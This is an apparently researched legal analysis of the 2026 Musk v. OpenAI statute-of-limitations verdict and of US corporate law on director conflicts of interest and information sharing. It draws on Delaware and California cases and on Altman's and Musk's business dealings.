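Musk filed the federal lawsuit on 5 August 2024. With a three-year limit, he had to show that he neither knew nor should have known of his claim before 5 August 2021. He sued Microsoft on 14 November 2024, so the cutoff for that claim was 14 November 2021. Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans* reports that the unjust enrichment claim had a two-year limit, which put its cutoff at 5 August 2022. MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026), summarising the verdict form, gives August 2021 as the cutoff for every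 claim against OpenAI's side, but the January order, like Local News Matters, gives a two-year limit for unjust enrichment.

| Date | Event | Musk's knowledge or response |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | The founders' talks about a for-profit break down | He later testified that he began to suspect he was being "swindled" |
| 31 August 2018 | Altman sends the term sheet for the for-profit arm | He received it and did not reply |
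| March 2019 | Altman sends a draft announcement, and OpenAI publishes it | He asked Altman to say that he had no financial interest |
| July 2019 | Microsoft's $1 billion investment becomes public | He accepted at trial that he knew |
| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment | He posted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft" |
| March 2021 | Microsoft invests $2 billion more | He said this deal did not alarm him |
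| 5 August 2021 | Cut-off for the charitable trust claim | |
| 14 November 2021 | Cut-off for the claim against Microsoft | |
| 5 August 2022 | Cut-off for the unjust enrichment claim | |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion | He said this was when he realised what had happened |

Musk had filed an earlier case in a California state court on 29 February 2024 and dropped it in June, a day before a hearing. Counting back three years from that filing would have moved the cut-off to early 2021, still after his post about Microsoft.

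### The term sheet

OpenAI's lawyers emphasized the term sheet because it described the for-profit arm and Musk had it nearly three years before the cut-off. The Verge's *Did Musk even read the OpenAI term sheet* (2026) reports that it was about four pages long. Musk testified, "I didn't read the fine print, just the headline", according to The Star's *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI* (2026). The Star's report dates the document to August 2017, a year before the date in the court's order, so the order is the better source for a chronology.

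Not reading a document is a weak defence to inquiry notice. A donor who receives a short paper proposing that his charity set up a business would normally read it, and a court can hold him to what he would have learned. But the judge had found no sign that Altman gave him the details of the profit cap, and the nonprofit moved its assets only after the for-profit arm existed, so a 2018 draft could at most have warned him that the nonprofit might move them.

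Zilis may have been involved in delivering the draft term sheet. The Verge's *Musk insists he wasn't kneecapping OpenAI* describes her forwarding Musk an email from Altman about the draft, whereas the order says that Altman sent Musk the term sheet. Both accounts can be true, and either way Musk received the document, so OpenAI had no need to argue that Zilis's knowledge counted as his. Imputation would have mattered if Altman had sent the draft only to Zilis and she had never passed it on.

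### What each side argued

In its summary judgment motion, OpenAI argued that the limitations period for Musk's claims began in September 2017, when by his own account he was already suspicious, and no later than 2019. It relied on Vera v. REL-BC, LLC (2021), a California appeal decision under which "actual knowledge is not necessary" if the facts should have prompted an investigation. OpenAI also argued that Musk understood the new structure well enough to protect himself from it, because he had asked Altman to disclaim any financial interest for him.

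At trial the defendants added an argument that did not depend on Musk's state of mind. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they said OpenAI had spent his donations years before the cut-off. If the injury was the misuse of that money, it must have happened by then. Microsoft's lawyer repeatedly returned to Musk's September 2020 post, which is the hardest item for Musk to explain because it contains his own conclusion about what OpenAI had become.

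Musk replied that he had never objected to a small, capped business that served the nonprofit. Altman had told him in a March 2019 message that investors were "clear that they should never expect a profit". Musk testified that Altman also reassured him by text after the 2020 post, according to Subburam's (2026) blog post *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense*. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the jury that Microsoft's 2023 investment was a "horse of a different color". On this account, Musk knew about the earlier deals but considered them harmless until OpenAI removed the caps on profits.

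The reassurances help explain why he might have stopped worrying, but they are less convincing as a reason not to check. By September 2020 he distrusted OpenAI enough to criticise it in public, and he had the money and lawyers to ask for its agreements with Microsoft.

### Why the judge left the question to a jury

In her January order, Judge Gonzalez Rogers denied OpenAI's request to throw out the fraud claim as filed too late. She was deciding only whether a reasonable jury could side with Musk, so she had to read the evidence in his favour. She cited an earlier appeal ruling that a party seeking to win on this point without a trial has an "extremely difficult burden", because notice of fraud is normally a question of fact.

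The judge did not treat Musk's suspicions in 2017 as decisive, because Altman and Brockman had then reassured him and he had continued to give money. Musk said that by 2019 OpenAI had changed gradually, and that its public statements were too "bare bones" to show how much. The judge concluded that a jury should choose between the two sides' competing accounts. Jolly suggests that OpenAI had a strong argument about the early suspicions, which the order did not finally reject.

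By the time the case reached the jury, the fraud claim was gone, leaving breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment and the claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. According to Local News Matters, the judge told jurors that a claim was late if Musk knew, or should have known, before the relevant date that he could bring it. Subburam writes that OpenAI first had to prove that the harm occurred before the cut-off. Musk could then save his claim by showing that he had not discovered the harm and had known of nothing that would have made a reasonable person suspicious.

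### Whether anyone relied on imputation

The available documents do not show that OpenAI asked the court to treat Zilis's knowledge as Musk's. Its summary judgment motion lists no authorities on agency law, and the visible part of its timing argument relies on what Musk himself said and received. The January order's analysis of the time limit does not mention Zilis, imputation or the "intel" that reached people close to Musk.

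In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Musk's relationship with Zilis was "highly relevant" to Zilis's credibility and to her "role as a conduit between Musk and OpenAI". The judge was deciding which evidence the jury could hear, and did not find that Zilis was Musk's legal agent. Evidence that she was a conduit could still bear on what Musk actually knew, because she may have told him things.

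Local News Matters' account of the jury instructions doesn't mention a rule about agents either. But the account summarizes 17 pages of instructions and may have left one out, so the full instructions and the transcript of closing arguments would be the places to check.

OpenAI probably had little to gain from arguing that Zilis's knowledge counted as Musk's. It already had documents that Musk himself had received, and imputation would have required a dispute about whom Zilis worked for and what she was free to tell him. Musk also did not say that he was unaware of the 2019 and 2021 deals. Imputation would have been most useful for the facts he said OpenAI had hidden, such as the transfer of its staff and intellectual property in 2019. To impute knowledge of the transfer to him, OpenAI would have had to prove that Zilis knew about it before the cut-off, that keeping Musk informed about OpenAI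 was part of her work for him, and that she owed OpenAI no duty to keep the transfer secret.

### The verdict and the appeal

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and Michigan Public (2026) reports that they were unanimous. They answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). The verdict also disposed of the claim against Microsoft.

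The jury was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers could have disagreed with it. She accepted its verdict the same day, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support it and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot". She had refused to dismiss it in January, but she was asking then whether Musk could possibly win. In May she had heard the witnesses and could decide whom she believed.

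OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called the result "a substantive one" in Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), while Molo called it "technical". Savitt is right that the jury had to make a factual judgement about timing, but it did not decide whether Altman or Brockman had wronged Musk, which both deny.

No source shows that the verdict depended on Zilis. The jurors gave no reasons, and they could have based it on the term sheet, Musk's own post or the date when OpenAI spent his money, without deciding anything about her.

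Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The Decoder's headline says he "appeals", but the article describes an announcement on X. These reports show that in May 2026 he intended to appeal, but they don't show that he filed an appeal. The lawsuit also included antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims, which the judge had put off to a second phase. A federal appeal usually has to wait for a final judgment on all the claims unless the judge enters an earlier one on some of them, so his time limit for appealing may not have started running with the verdict.

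If the appeal goes ahead, the advisory jury could complicate it. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. Under Rule 52 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the judge must make her own findings of fact, which the appeals court may overturn only if they are clearly wrong. Any such findings would be the best evidence of whether the judge thought that what Zilis knew, or what she told Musk, mattered.

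## Deciding when a personal relationship or outside interest must be disclosed

Long before a dispute reaches a jury, a board has to decide whether a personal relationship must be disclosed. The jury in Musk v. Altman did not have to decide whether Zilis should have told OpenAI's directors that Musk was the father of her children.

Boards and courts ask much the same four questions. Does the director or officer have a tie to someone who stands to gain or lose from the decision? Is the tie strong enough to affect judgement? Did the other directors know the important facts about it? Who then made the decision? Having a tie is not in itself misconduct. Under section 144 of Delaware's corporation law, a company may do business with one of its own directors if the other directors know of the interest and those without a conflict approve the deal in good faith.

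Whether a director should disclose a personal relationship or outside interest depends on what the board is deciding. A director whose brother runs a chip company can vote on the lab's parental leave policy without mentioning him, but she should tell the board about him before it discusses buying chips.

### How Delaware courts judge friendship, family and money

Delaware courts presume that a director is independent, so anyone challenging that independence must point to facts that show more than ordinary friendship. In Beam v. Stewart (2004), a shareholder of Martha Stewart's media company argued that its directors could not fairly decide whether to sue Stewart because they and Stewart moved in the same social circles, went to the same weddings and called each other friends. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled that these facts alone did not cast doubt on the directors' independence, even though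 Stewart held 94% of the votes.

The same court reached a different result in Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), a case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell. One director owed his career to the chief executive's family, which had also led a campaign to name a college building after him. The court doubted that he could impartially decide whether to sue the chief executive. He had once voted against the chief executive on a question of governance, but the court thought suing him was a very different matter.

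Musk's pay at Tesla led to a more detailed ruling. In 2018 the board gave him stock options worth up to $55.8 billion, and a stockholder, Richard Tornetta, sued. In *Tornetta v. Musk*, McCormick (2024), who heads Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, examined each director's ties to Musk. She had heard a full trial, while the state's Supreme Court in Beam and Marchand had only the shareholders' allegations.

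| Director | Ties to Musk | McCormick's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimbal Musk | Brother | Beholden to Musk |
| Antonio Gracias | Over 20 years of business dealings; close friendship and shared family holidays; Tesla stock worth about $1 billion by 2021 | Beholden to Musk |
| James Murdoch | Friendship, and family holidays together before he joined the board | Beholden to Musk |
| Ira Ehrenpreis | A 15-year relationship; more than $200 million from some of his Tesla options | Acted as if beholden in the pay talks |
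| Robyn Denholm | No personal relationship; $280 million from selling some of her options, which she called "life-changing" | Acted as if beholden in the pay talks |
| Brad Buss | No personal relationship; about 44% of his wealth came from Musk's companies | Acted as if beholden in the pay talks |

McCormick reasoned that ties that would not matter separately may matter together, and no single fact decided the matter. She dismissed as "an irrelevant joke" a tweet in which Ehrenpreis professed his love for Musk. She also looked at how the directors behaved. Ehrenpreis, who chaired the pay committee, testified that "We were not on different sides of things", and she found that nobody had seriously negotiated with Musk.

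Musk had recused himself from every vote on the plan, but that did little good because he had proposed the terms and controlled the timetable. Tesla's general counsel, Todd Maron, who had once been Musk's divorce lawyer, was a main go-between for Musk and the committee. McCormick found it unclear whose side Maron thought he was on. Maron had no vote, so a board that examined only its own members would have missed his ties to Musk. McCormick's test for control over a transaction includes ties to "key managers or advisors who play a critical role in presenting options". An informal adviser to a lab could fit that description.

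The defendants then lost their best protection because of poor disclosure. Once McCormick had found that Musk controlled the transaction, they had to prove that the plan was entirely fair in both process and price. A fully informed vote of the other stockholders would have shifted that burden to Tornetta. Tesla had held a vote, but its proxy statement wrongly described key directors as independent, so the vote was not fully informed. The burden stayed with the defendants, they failed to meet it, and McCormick cancelled the award.

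### What remains of the Tesla ruling

Tesla appointed two directors to reconsider the award, and one left the committee because of social ties with Musk, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Stockholders approved the award again in June 2024, but McCormick declined to revise her decision, according to another firm, Katten.

On 19 December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's pay award. According to Holland & Knight (2025), the court reasoned that Musk had done the work and that cancelling his pay six years later was unfair to him. Tornetta received $1 in nominal damages (Bell, Kristy and Grasso, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Rescission*).

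The court did not rule on whether McCormick was right about Musk's control or the directors' independence. The justices had "varying views on the liability determination" (quoted in O'Connell, 2025, *Current Month (December 2025)*). McCormick's opinion is therefore still a good guide to the evidence a Delaware judge may want to see, but a lawyer should be cautious about citing it as proof that holidays and shared investments make a director beholden.

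By then, Delaware's legislature had changed the test through Senate Bill 21, passed in March 2025, which Holland & Knight describes as an attempt to stop companies leaving the state. Under the rewritten section 144, a family, financial, professional or other relationship counts if one would reasonably expect it to impair the director's objectivity. If a listed company's board has determined that a director meets the stock exchange's independence rules, courts presume she is disinterested in any deal she is not a party to. A challenger needs substantial, specific facts to overcome that presumption.

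The amendments also narrowed the definition of a controlling stockholder. A stockholder who has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to choose a majority of the board now counts as controlling only if they hold at least a third of the votes and have managerial power. Musk had 21.9% of Tesla's stock when the board approved his pay, so he probably would not have met the new definition.

The presumption doesn't yet help OpenAI Group's directors, because the company is not listed. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has filed confidentially for a stock market listing. After a listing, outsiders would find it much harder to challenge the board's view of who is independent, so the questions the board asks its members before deciding would matter more.

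### California's rule for nonprofits

A separate California statute, section 5233 of the Corporations Code, covers self-dealing by directors of charities. It defines a transaction as self-dealing if the nonprofit is a party to it, a director has a "material financial interest" in it, and none of three exemptions applies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted this definition in its March 2025 order.

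The first exemption covers transactions that the attorney general approves, or that a court approves in a case to which the attorney general is a party. Under the second, the board may approve a transaction in advance if it knows the facts and does not count the interested director's vote. The transaction must be fair and for the nonprofit's benefit, and the board must have investigated whether it could reasonably have got a better one. The third lets a committee approve an urgent transaction under similar conditions, provided the full board ratifies it at its next meeting.

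These conditions are more demanding than Delaware's, since section 144 does not require directors to look for a better deal. But section 5233 covers only financial interests, so it does not apply to a friendship or a love affair unless money is involved. It also covers only the nonprofit's own transactions. OpenAI's for-profit arm probably signs most of OpenAI's commercial contracts, so anyone alleging self-dealing would have to check which entity signed the contract.

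### Who may enforce it

Only the attorney general, the nonprofit itself, a member suing in its name, a director, an officer, or a person to whom the attorney general has granted "relator" status (permission to sue in the public interest) may sue under section 5233. Any plaintiff other than the attorney general must join the attorney general as a party.

In the motion that led to the March 2025 order, Musk and Zilis asked the court to stop OpenAI doing business with any company in which a defendant had a material financial interest. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused. Neither Musk nor Zilis was still a director or officer, and the attorney general had not answered their request for relator status. They argued that they qualified as members, but she held that having once been members was "insufficient as a matter of law." She dismissed the self-dealing claim without considering whether anyone at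 OpenAI had engaged in self-dealing.

Musk did better with his separate claim that his donations had created a charitable trust. For purposes of that motion, the judge accepted that a person who sets up a trust can sue to enforce it. A large donor may therefore have another basis for suing, but must first show that the gifts created a trust. The judge called that question "a toss-up" in Musk's case.

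In practice, enforcing section 5233 depends mostly on insiders and the attorney general. A journalist, a rival or a junior employee may be unable to sue even with good evidence of a hidden interest. A director can sue, though few will want to take their colleagues to court. The California Supreme Court held in Turner v. Victoria (2023) that a director who sues while in office can continue the case after losing the seat, so a director who is willing to sue has reason to file before leaving.

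An outsider can send the evidence to the attorney general and ask for relator status, but Musk's experience suggests that a reply may take a long time. Stockholders in the for-profit company have more options because Delaware law lets them sue on its behalf. However, their limited access to its records makes a hidden tie hard to prove.

### Zilis's tie to Musk

OpenAI's directors did not know until July 2022 that Musk was the father of Zilis's twins. Having children with someone is a much stronger tie than the friendships in Beam. According to Gold, Zilis at first regarded Musk as a sperm donor. A board might have given that less weight than a marriage, but that was for the other directors to judge.

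Her relationship with Musk was irrelevant to much of the board's work, since he had left OpenAI and had no reported financial interest in it. But it mattered whenever the directors discussed what to tell him, how to answer his criticism or what to do if Tesla recruited OpenAI's researchers. Once he was planning a competing lab, it was relevant to almost everything the board did.

Zilis's confidentiality agreement helps explain her silence but is a weak excuse for it, because a private promise does not release a director from the duty of loyalty. She could have told the board that she had a close personal connection to Musk that she was not free to describe, and offered to leave the room when the board discussed him. If the agreement prohibited even that, she could have resigned.

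She testified that the relationship did not affect her conduct as a director. Her votes for the Microsoft deals support her testimony but don't settle the question, because the director in Marchand had also voted against the man he was close to, and the court still doubted his independence.

If Zilis called her relationship with Musk platonic, as Brockman testified, the directors who let her stay lacked some of the relevant facts, much as Tesla's stockholders did when they approved Musk's pay. But the directors knew by then that she had children with him, which was the most important fact, and they could have asked for the rest. Section 5233 would have been little help to anyone who objected, because nobody has reported that she had a financial interest in any of OpenAI's transactions.

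### Altman's outside holdings

Altman's potential conflicts, by contrast, are financial, and many of them are now public. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a list of nine companies that Altman had invested in and that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) gives the values of his stakes at the end of 2025, including $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing. Altman has no direct shareholding in OpenAI.

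The size of Altman's stake in a company matters more than the size of its contract with OpenAI. OpenAI has a $10 billion computing deal with the chip maker Cerebras, but Altman's stake there was worth $3.2 million, less than a thousandth of the $4 billion fortune Forbes estimates he has, so it is unlikely to sway him. He also owns about a third of Helion, a stake equal to roughly two-fifths of Forbes's estimate, and no board could reasonably treat that as minor.

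Accounts differ on how much OpenAI's directors knew about Altman's investments. Altman testified that he fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself as appropriate, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). In a letter to him, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the board that dismissed him in 2023 was troubled by how little it knew about his investments. Without fuller disclosure, the board reportedly could not tell how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals. Altman attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

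A disclosure can also be literally accurate but incomplete. Molo challenged Altman's 2023 statement to a Senate committee that he had no equity in OpenAI, because Altman had an indirect interest through another company's investment. Filings once showed Altman as the owner of more than 75% of the OpenAI Startup Fund. But OpenAI told Fortune (2024) that he would not profit from it, and he gave up control of the fund that year. Boards should therefore ask about indirect and nominal holdings as well as shares a person owns outright.

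The Helion deal is a good test of what recusal means. Altman chaired Helion's board. In late 2022 he asked OpenAI's directors to explore working with the company and vouched for it as a good deal. In 2024 OpenAI signed an agreement that gave it the opportunity to buy power in future. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign. When Molo asked what the recusal had involved, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", according to the technology news site GeekWire.

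That is much narrower than also withdrawing from the discussion and the papers. He would have found it hard to avoid the subject altogether, since he said "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI went on securing energy and computing power. In his favour, OpenAI has never bought power from Helion, and he left Helion's board in March 2026 while the two companies were exploring a larger deal.

Altman took part in OpenAI's negotiations with Reddit, which led to a $200 million data deal in May 2024. His Reddit shares were worth more than $600 million on their first day of trading that year. Molo said Altman had an "obvious conflict". Altman replied that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the most about it. He said other people were in the room and the board was to approve any final terms.

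He called this a "standard corporate recusal", though it included negotiating the deal. But section 144 does not require recusal. It allows an interested officer to negotiate if the disinterested directors know about his interest and his role in the talks, and then approve the terms in good faith. If Altman's account is right, the Reddit deal might well meet that standard. The minutes should show what the directors knew.

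McCormick's ruling suggests that final approval means less when the interested person has shaped the proposal. Altman doesn't have a block of shares like Musk's at Tesla, but he has other influence over the board. He testified that he would return in 2023 only if the old directors left and a new board came in that "would work with me". That doesn't make the new directors beholden to him, but a judge would want to know how OpenAI chose them. His colleagues may have conflicts too. According to the House committee's letter, Brockman has stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and a share of Altman's family fund. Brockman would therefore be a poor choice to review Altman's interests.

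The letter also describes a larger Helion proposal, again relying on the *Wall Street Journal*. Altman reportedly suggested that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times Helion's previous valuation. On paper, that would have raised the value of his own stake from under $2 billion to more than $11 billion. Some employees reportedly stayed out of a Slack channel about the proposal because they feared their comments would end up in court. The letter does not say that OpenAI made the investment.

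### The official inquiries of May 2026

James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House committee, sent the letter on 8 May 2026. He asked for a briefing and for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015, both by 22 May. He also asked for the records of an audit committee that the board set up after Altman's return to review directors' and officers' conflicts. According to the letter, OpenAI had not disclosed details of that committee's work.

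Four days later, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine OpenAI's filings with particular care. They alleged that Altman has "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. They also argued that state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" of the shares through pooled investments, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026). Altman has rejected the claims of self-dealing made in Musk's lawsuit, and the SEC declined to comment.

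The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit, were not among the ten. Those ten have no power to sue under section 5233, which may be why they turned to the SEC. Both letters contain allegations and requests rather than findings, and the court in Musk's case did not rule on Altman's conflicts either.

If OpenAI went public, it would have to disclose more. SEC rules require a company that goes public to describe transactions above $120,000 in which a director or executive officer has a direct or indirect material interest. For each contract with a company in which Altman holds a stake, OpenAI would have to decide whether the stake is large enough to report.

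## Deciding what may pass between companies that share a director or chief executive

Once a board member discloses a second loyalty, the board must decide what that person may take to the other company. Information moves most easily, because a director can't forget at one meeting what she learned at another. When one person runs both companies, that person can also move staff and computer chips between them.

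### When a director may tell an investor what the board knows

In *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al* (2013), Laster, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, considered a board that had withheld information from one of its directors. Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a founder of OTK, the company's largest stockholder with about 13.9%. In March 2013 OTK announced that it would nominate its own candidates for the board. The other directors then prepared a deal that would transfer a Miami Beach hotel and a subsidiary to a group controlled by one of them. The company's lawyer told Kalisman that no deal was under consideration. Days later the lawyer emailed him nearly 400 pages of documents for a vote the next day.

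Kalisman sued and asked for the legal advice the board had received. The company refused, citing attorney-client privilege, the right to keep communications with one's lawyers confidential. Laster ruled largely for Kalisman. A director's right to information is "essentially unfettered", he wrote, and the board's lawyers advise all the directors jointly, so the majority cannot use the privilege against one of them. He recognised three limits:

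- An agreement made in advance can narrow what a director may see.
- The board can openly form a committee that excludes the director, and the committee can keep its own lawyers' advice private, at least while its work requires it.
- The board can withhold legal advice once the director and the company are so clearly opponents that he can't reasonably think its lawyers also act for him.

The last of these applied only from 30 March, the day of the vote, because the other directors had misled Kalisman until then. They also argued that he would misuse the advice. Laster said fear of misuse was not enough, because the company could sue him if he did misuse it, though concrete evidence might have changed the result.

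The case gives less guidance on whether Kalisman could pass the advice to OTK. Laster wrote that a stockholder is "generally entitled to the same information as the director" when everyone understands that the director represents that stockholder. But Kalisman had promised not to share privileged material with OTK, so Laster did not have to decide the point. *Must Designated Directors Keep A Secret?* (2013) noted that Laster's statement seemed to conflict with a 1993 ruling of the same court.

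Another judge of that court had to decide it eleven years later. The investor Carl Icahn's funds owned about 1.4% of Illumina, a gene-sequencing company, and proposed three directors in 2023. The stockholders elected one, Andrew Teno, an employee of another Icahn company. Teno gave Icahn confidential board material, including legal advice, and the funds used it to draft a complaint against Illumina's current and former directors. Fioravanti (2024), in *Icahn Partners LP et al. v. Francis deSouza et al*, ordered the material struck from the complaint.

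Fioravanti accepted that Teno could see the documents himself. He then reviewed three decades of cases and found two situations in which a director may share board information with a stockholder. In one, the stockholder put the director on the board, through a contractual right or its own voting power. In the other, the director also controls the stockholder or owes it fiduciary duties, as the manager of a venture capital fund does. The courts reason that such a person has "only one brain" and cannot keep what he knows from the fund.

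Neither circumstance applied to Teno. Icahn's funds had nominated him but had no right to appoint him, and their small stake did not decide the election. He was an ordinary employee of an Icahn company and did not control the funds. He had also agreed to follow Illumina's code of conduct, which barred directors from giving confidential information to others. Fioravanti left open whether other circumstances might permit sharing. He was ruling on what the complaint could contain and did not hold Teno liable.

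Teno's best argument was that nobody objected when he told another director at a board dinner that he gave Icahn "the important stuff". Fioravanti was not persuaded, partly because Illumina posted confidentiality notices soon after the dinner on the website where directors read their papers. A company that hears such a remark should object in writing at once, since a judge might treat a longer silence as consent.

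Weinstein, Richter and de Wied report in *The Limits on Sharing Confidential Information with Activists* that the Delaware Supreme Court declined to hear an early appeal in April 2024. They warn that the line between nominating and designating a director is less clear than the ruling suggests, because many agreements let an investor "designate nominees" whom the other stockholders may still reject. To avoid that argument, an investor and a lab should state in their contract whether the director may share information, with whom, and whether that includes legal advice.

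Even permitted sharing has limits. Fioravanti noted that the investor may not pass the information on freely, and that receiving it can restrict the investor's trading in the company's stock. Suppose a cloud provider has a contractual right to a seat on a lab's board. The director who fills that seat may tell the provider that the lab is short of computing power, but once the two companies start renegotiating their supply contract, the lab's board should openly form a committee that excludes her. Competition law may also forbid some exchanges that company law allows.

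A director's right to share information with the investor also makes it easier to impute the director's knowledge to the investor, because no duty of secrecy stands in the way. An investor with a contractual board seat will therefore find it harder to deny knowing what its director knew.

### Applying the rule to OpenAI

Microsoft has no appointee on OpenAI Group's board through whom it could claim a right to board information. The Foundation does have such an appointee, so information can pass freely between the Foundation and OpenAI Group.

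Zilis's position on OpenAI's board resembled Teno's at Illumina. She worked for Musk's companies, but he had no right to appoint her. A lawyer for her could argue that OpenAI's leaders knew she represented him. But asking a director to help manage a difficult founder does not give her permission to show him board papers. She denies discussing her board work with him.

A lab can also set conditions on the information it gives investors directly. Musk and xAI alleged that OpenAI forbade its investors to back competitors. Altman denied this in a declaration about OpenAI's October 2024 funding round, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted in its March 2025 order. He said that certain investors were due to receive confidential information regularly, and that OpenAI had told them it would end that access if they made "non-passive investments" in a competitor.

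### One man on both sides: Tesla and SolarCity

In 2016 Tesla bought SolarCity, a solar panel company founded by Musk's cousins Peter and Lyndon Rive. Musk was Tesla's chief executive, chaired both boards and owned about 22% of each company. SolarCity was running short of cash. Tesla stockholders sued, alleging that Musk had made Tesla overpay to rescue SolarCity.

*In Re Tesla Motors, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (Slights, 2022) found after an eleven-day trial that Musk was "more involved in the process than a conflicted fiduciary should be". He talked to SolarCity's management and to Tesla's bankers without Tesla's board knowing.

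| Date in 2016 | What Musk did | What Tesla's board did |
|---|---|---|
| February | Discussed a purchase with Lyndon Rive after a meeting on SolarCity's cash, then had Tesla's finance chief prepare an analysis | Declined to proceed, and declined again in March |
| May | Told Rive that Tesla's offer would come with a bridge loan (short-term finance until the deal closed) | Agreed on 31 May to explore a purchase, but later refused the loan |
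| 20 June | Appeared to propose a 30% premium, or $28.50 a share, when the bankers recommended $25 to $27 | Approved an offer worth $26.50 to $28.50 after he left the room |
| July | Set up daily meetings with the bankers, who told him on 21 July that Tesla should lower its offer | Heard the same advice on 22 July and cut the offer |

Tesla's board had recused Musk from voting on the deal but let him join "high-level strategic discussions" because he knew the solar business. Slights thought the arrangement was imprecise and loosely enforced. In July, for example, Musk, who was also SolarCity's chairman, learned a day before Tesla's board did that Tesla's bankers wanted to cut the price. Earlier that month he had told Rive, SolarCity's chief executive, that Tesla's board would not authorise the loan, which revealed part of Tesla's negotiating position.

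On appeal, Valihura (2023), in *In Re Tesla Motors, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*, listed eleven flaws that the trial judge, Slights, had found in the process. Most concerned Musk's contacts and interventions. One was that his brother Kimbal, who owned SolarCity stock and had borrowed against it, took part in the discussions and the vote. Another was that Musk was involved in hiring Tesla's law firm. The law firm Goodwin (2022) concluded that directors without a conflict should choose the advisers, and quoted Slights's remark that Musk "should not have been involved in the selection of counsel". Slights nevertheless found that Tesla's firm had been independent and effective.

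Musk still won. Slights assumed in the plaintiffs' favour that Musk controlled Tesla, so Musk had to prove entire fairness, as the defendants had to in the pay case. The evidence that the board had refused him helped him most. The board turned down the deal twice, rejected the loan, and lowered its offer from 0.122 to 0.131 Tesla shares for each SolarCity share to 0.110. Robyn Denholm, a director with no financial interest in SolarCity, led the negotiations, and Slights found her an "extraordinarily credible" witness. About 85% of the votes cast by Tesla's stockholders were in favour of the deal.

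The plaintiffs also weakened their case on price by arguing only that SolarCity was insolvent and its stock worthless. Slights found that it was solvent and valuable, with billions of dollars due from customers over the following decades, and the plaintiffs had given him no other figure to compare with the price Tesla paid. The Supreme Court thought he was wrong to rely on one SolarCity stock price, but it upheld his decision in June 2023 on the remaining evidence.

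Running a deal this way is still risky, even though Musk won the SolarCity case. The case lasted almost seven years, and the other directors settled before trial for $60 million, which insurers paid. Tesla could have formed a committee of independent directors, as SolarCity did, and nobody explained at trial why it hadn't. Musk lost at trial in the case over his pay, partly because nobody had negotiated with him as Denholm did over SolarCity.

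### Tesla and xAI

SolarCity was a single purchase, and a court could examine its price. Musk's critics say that xAI has benefited from many smaller transfers, some of which may have had no price.

The best-known case concerns Nvidia's H100 chips, which labs use to train AI models. In June 2024 CNBC reported that, according to internal Nvidia emails, Musk had redirected 12,000 of them from Tesla to X, his social media company, and Tesla would get chips from X's later orders in return. Musk replied publicly that Tesla had nowhere to switch the chips on, so they would have sat in a warehouse. If he was right, Tesla may have lost little. But chips were scarce, so an early delivery was worth money even to a company that could not use it. Tesla's independent directors could have asked what X would pay to go first.

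Stockholders brought two lawsuits about xAI that month in Delaware. These were derivative suits, in which stockholders sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In Re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2026) summarises the allegations:

- Musk took for himself a business opportunity that belonged to Tesla by founding xAI.
- He hired Tesla employees to work for xAI and Twitter, as X was formerly called.
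- He diverted chips from Tesla to both companies.
- He used Tesla's data to develop xAI's products.
- Tesla's other directors failed to supervise him.

The plaintiffs say at least 11 employees moved, and they want Musk to hand his stake in xAI to Tesla, according to Basenor's *xAI-Tesla 'Digital Optimus' Deal Could Sink Musk in Court*, a vendor's blog post and so a weak source. Musk's lawyers reply that the companies don't compete because xAI does general AI research, while Tesla makes cars and uses AI as a tool.

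The remedy has a precedent in Guth v. Loft (1939). The Delaware Supreme Court required the president of Loft, a confectionery company, to give Loft his shares in Pepsi-Cola, a business he had built up with Loft's money and staff. The court asked, among other things, whether the new business was in Loft's line of business and whether Loft could have afforded it. Tesla could certainly have afforded an AI lab, but it is harder to say whether general AI was in its line of business in 2023. Tesla's own statements to investors about self-driving cars and robots would be important evidence.

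Basenor argues that Musk weakened his defence in March 2026 by publicly discussing Digital Optimus, a joint project of Tesla and xAI. His comments help the plaintiffs a little, but two companies can work together without being in the same business, and a project in 2026 is weak evidence of what Tesla might have done three years earlier.

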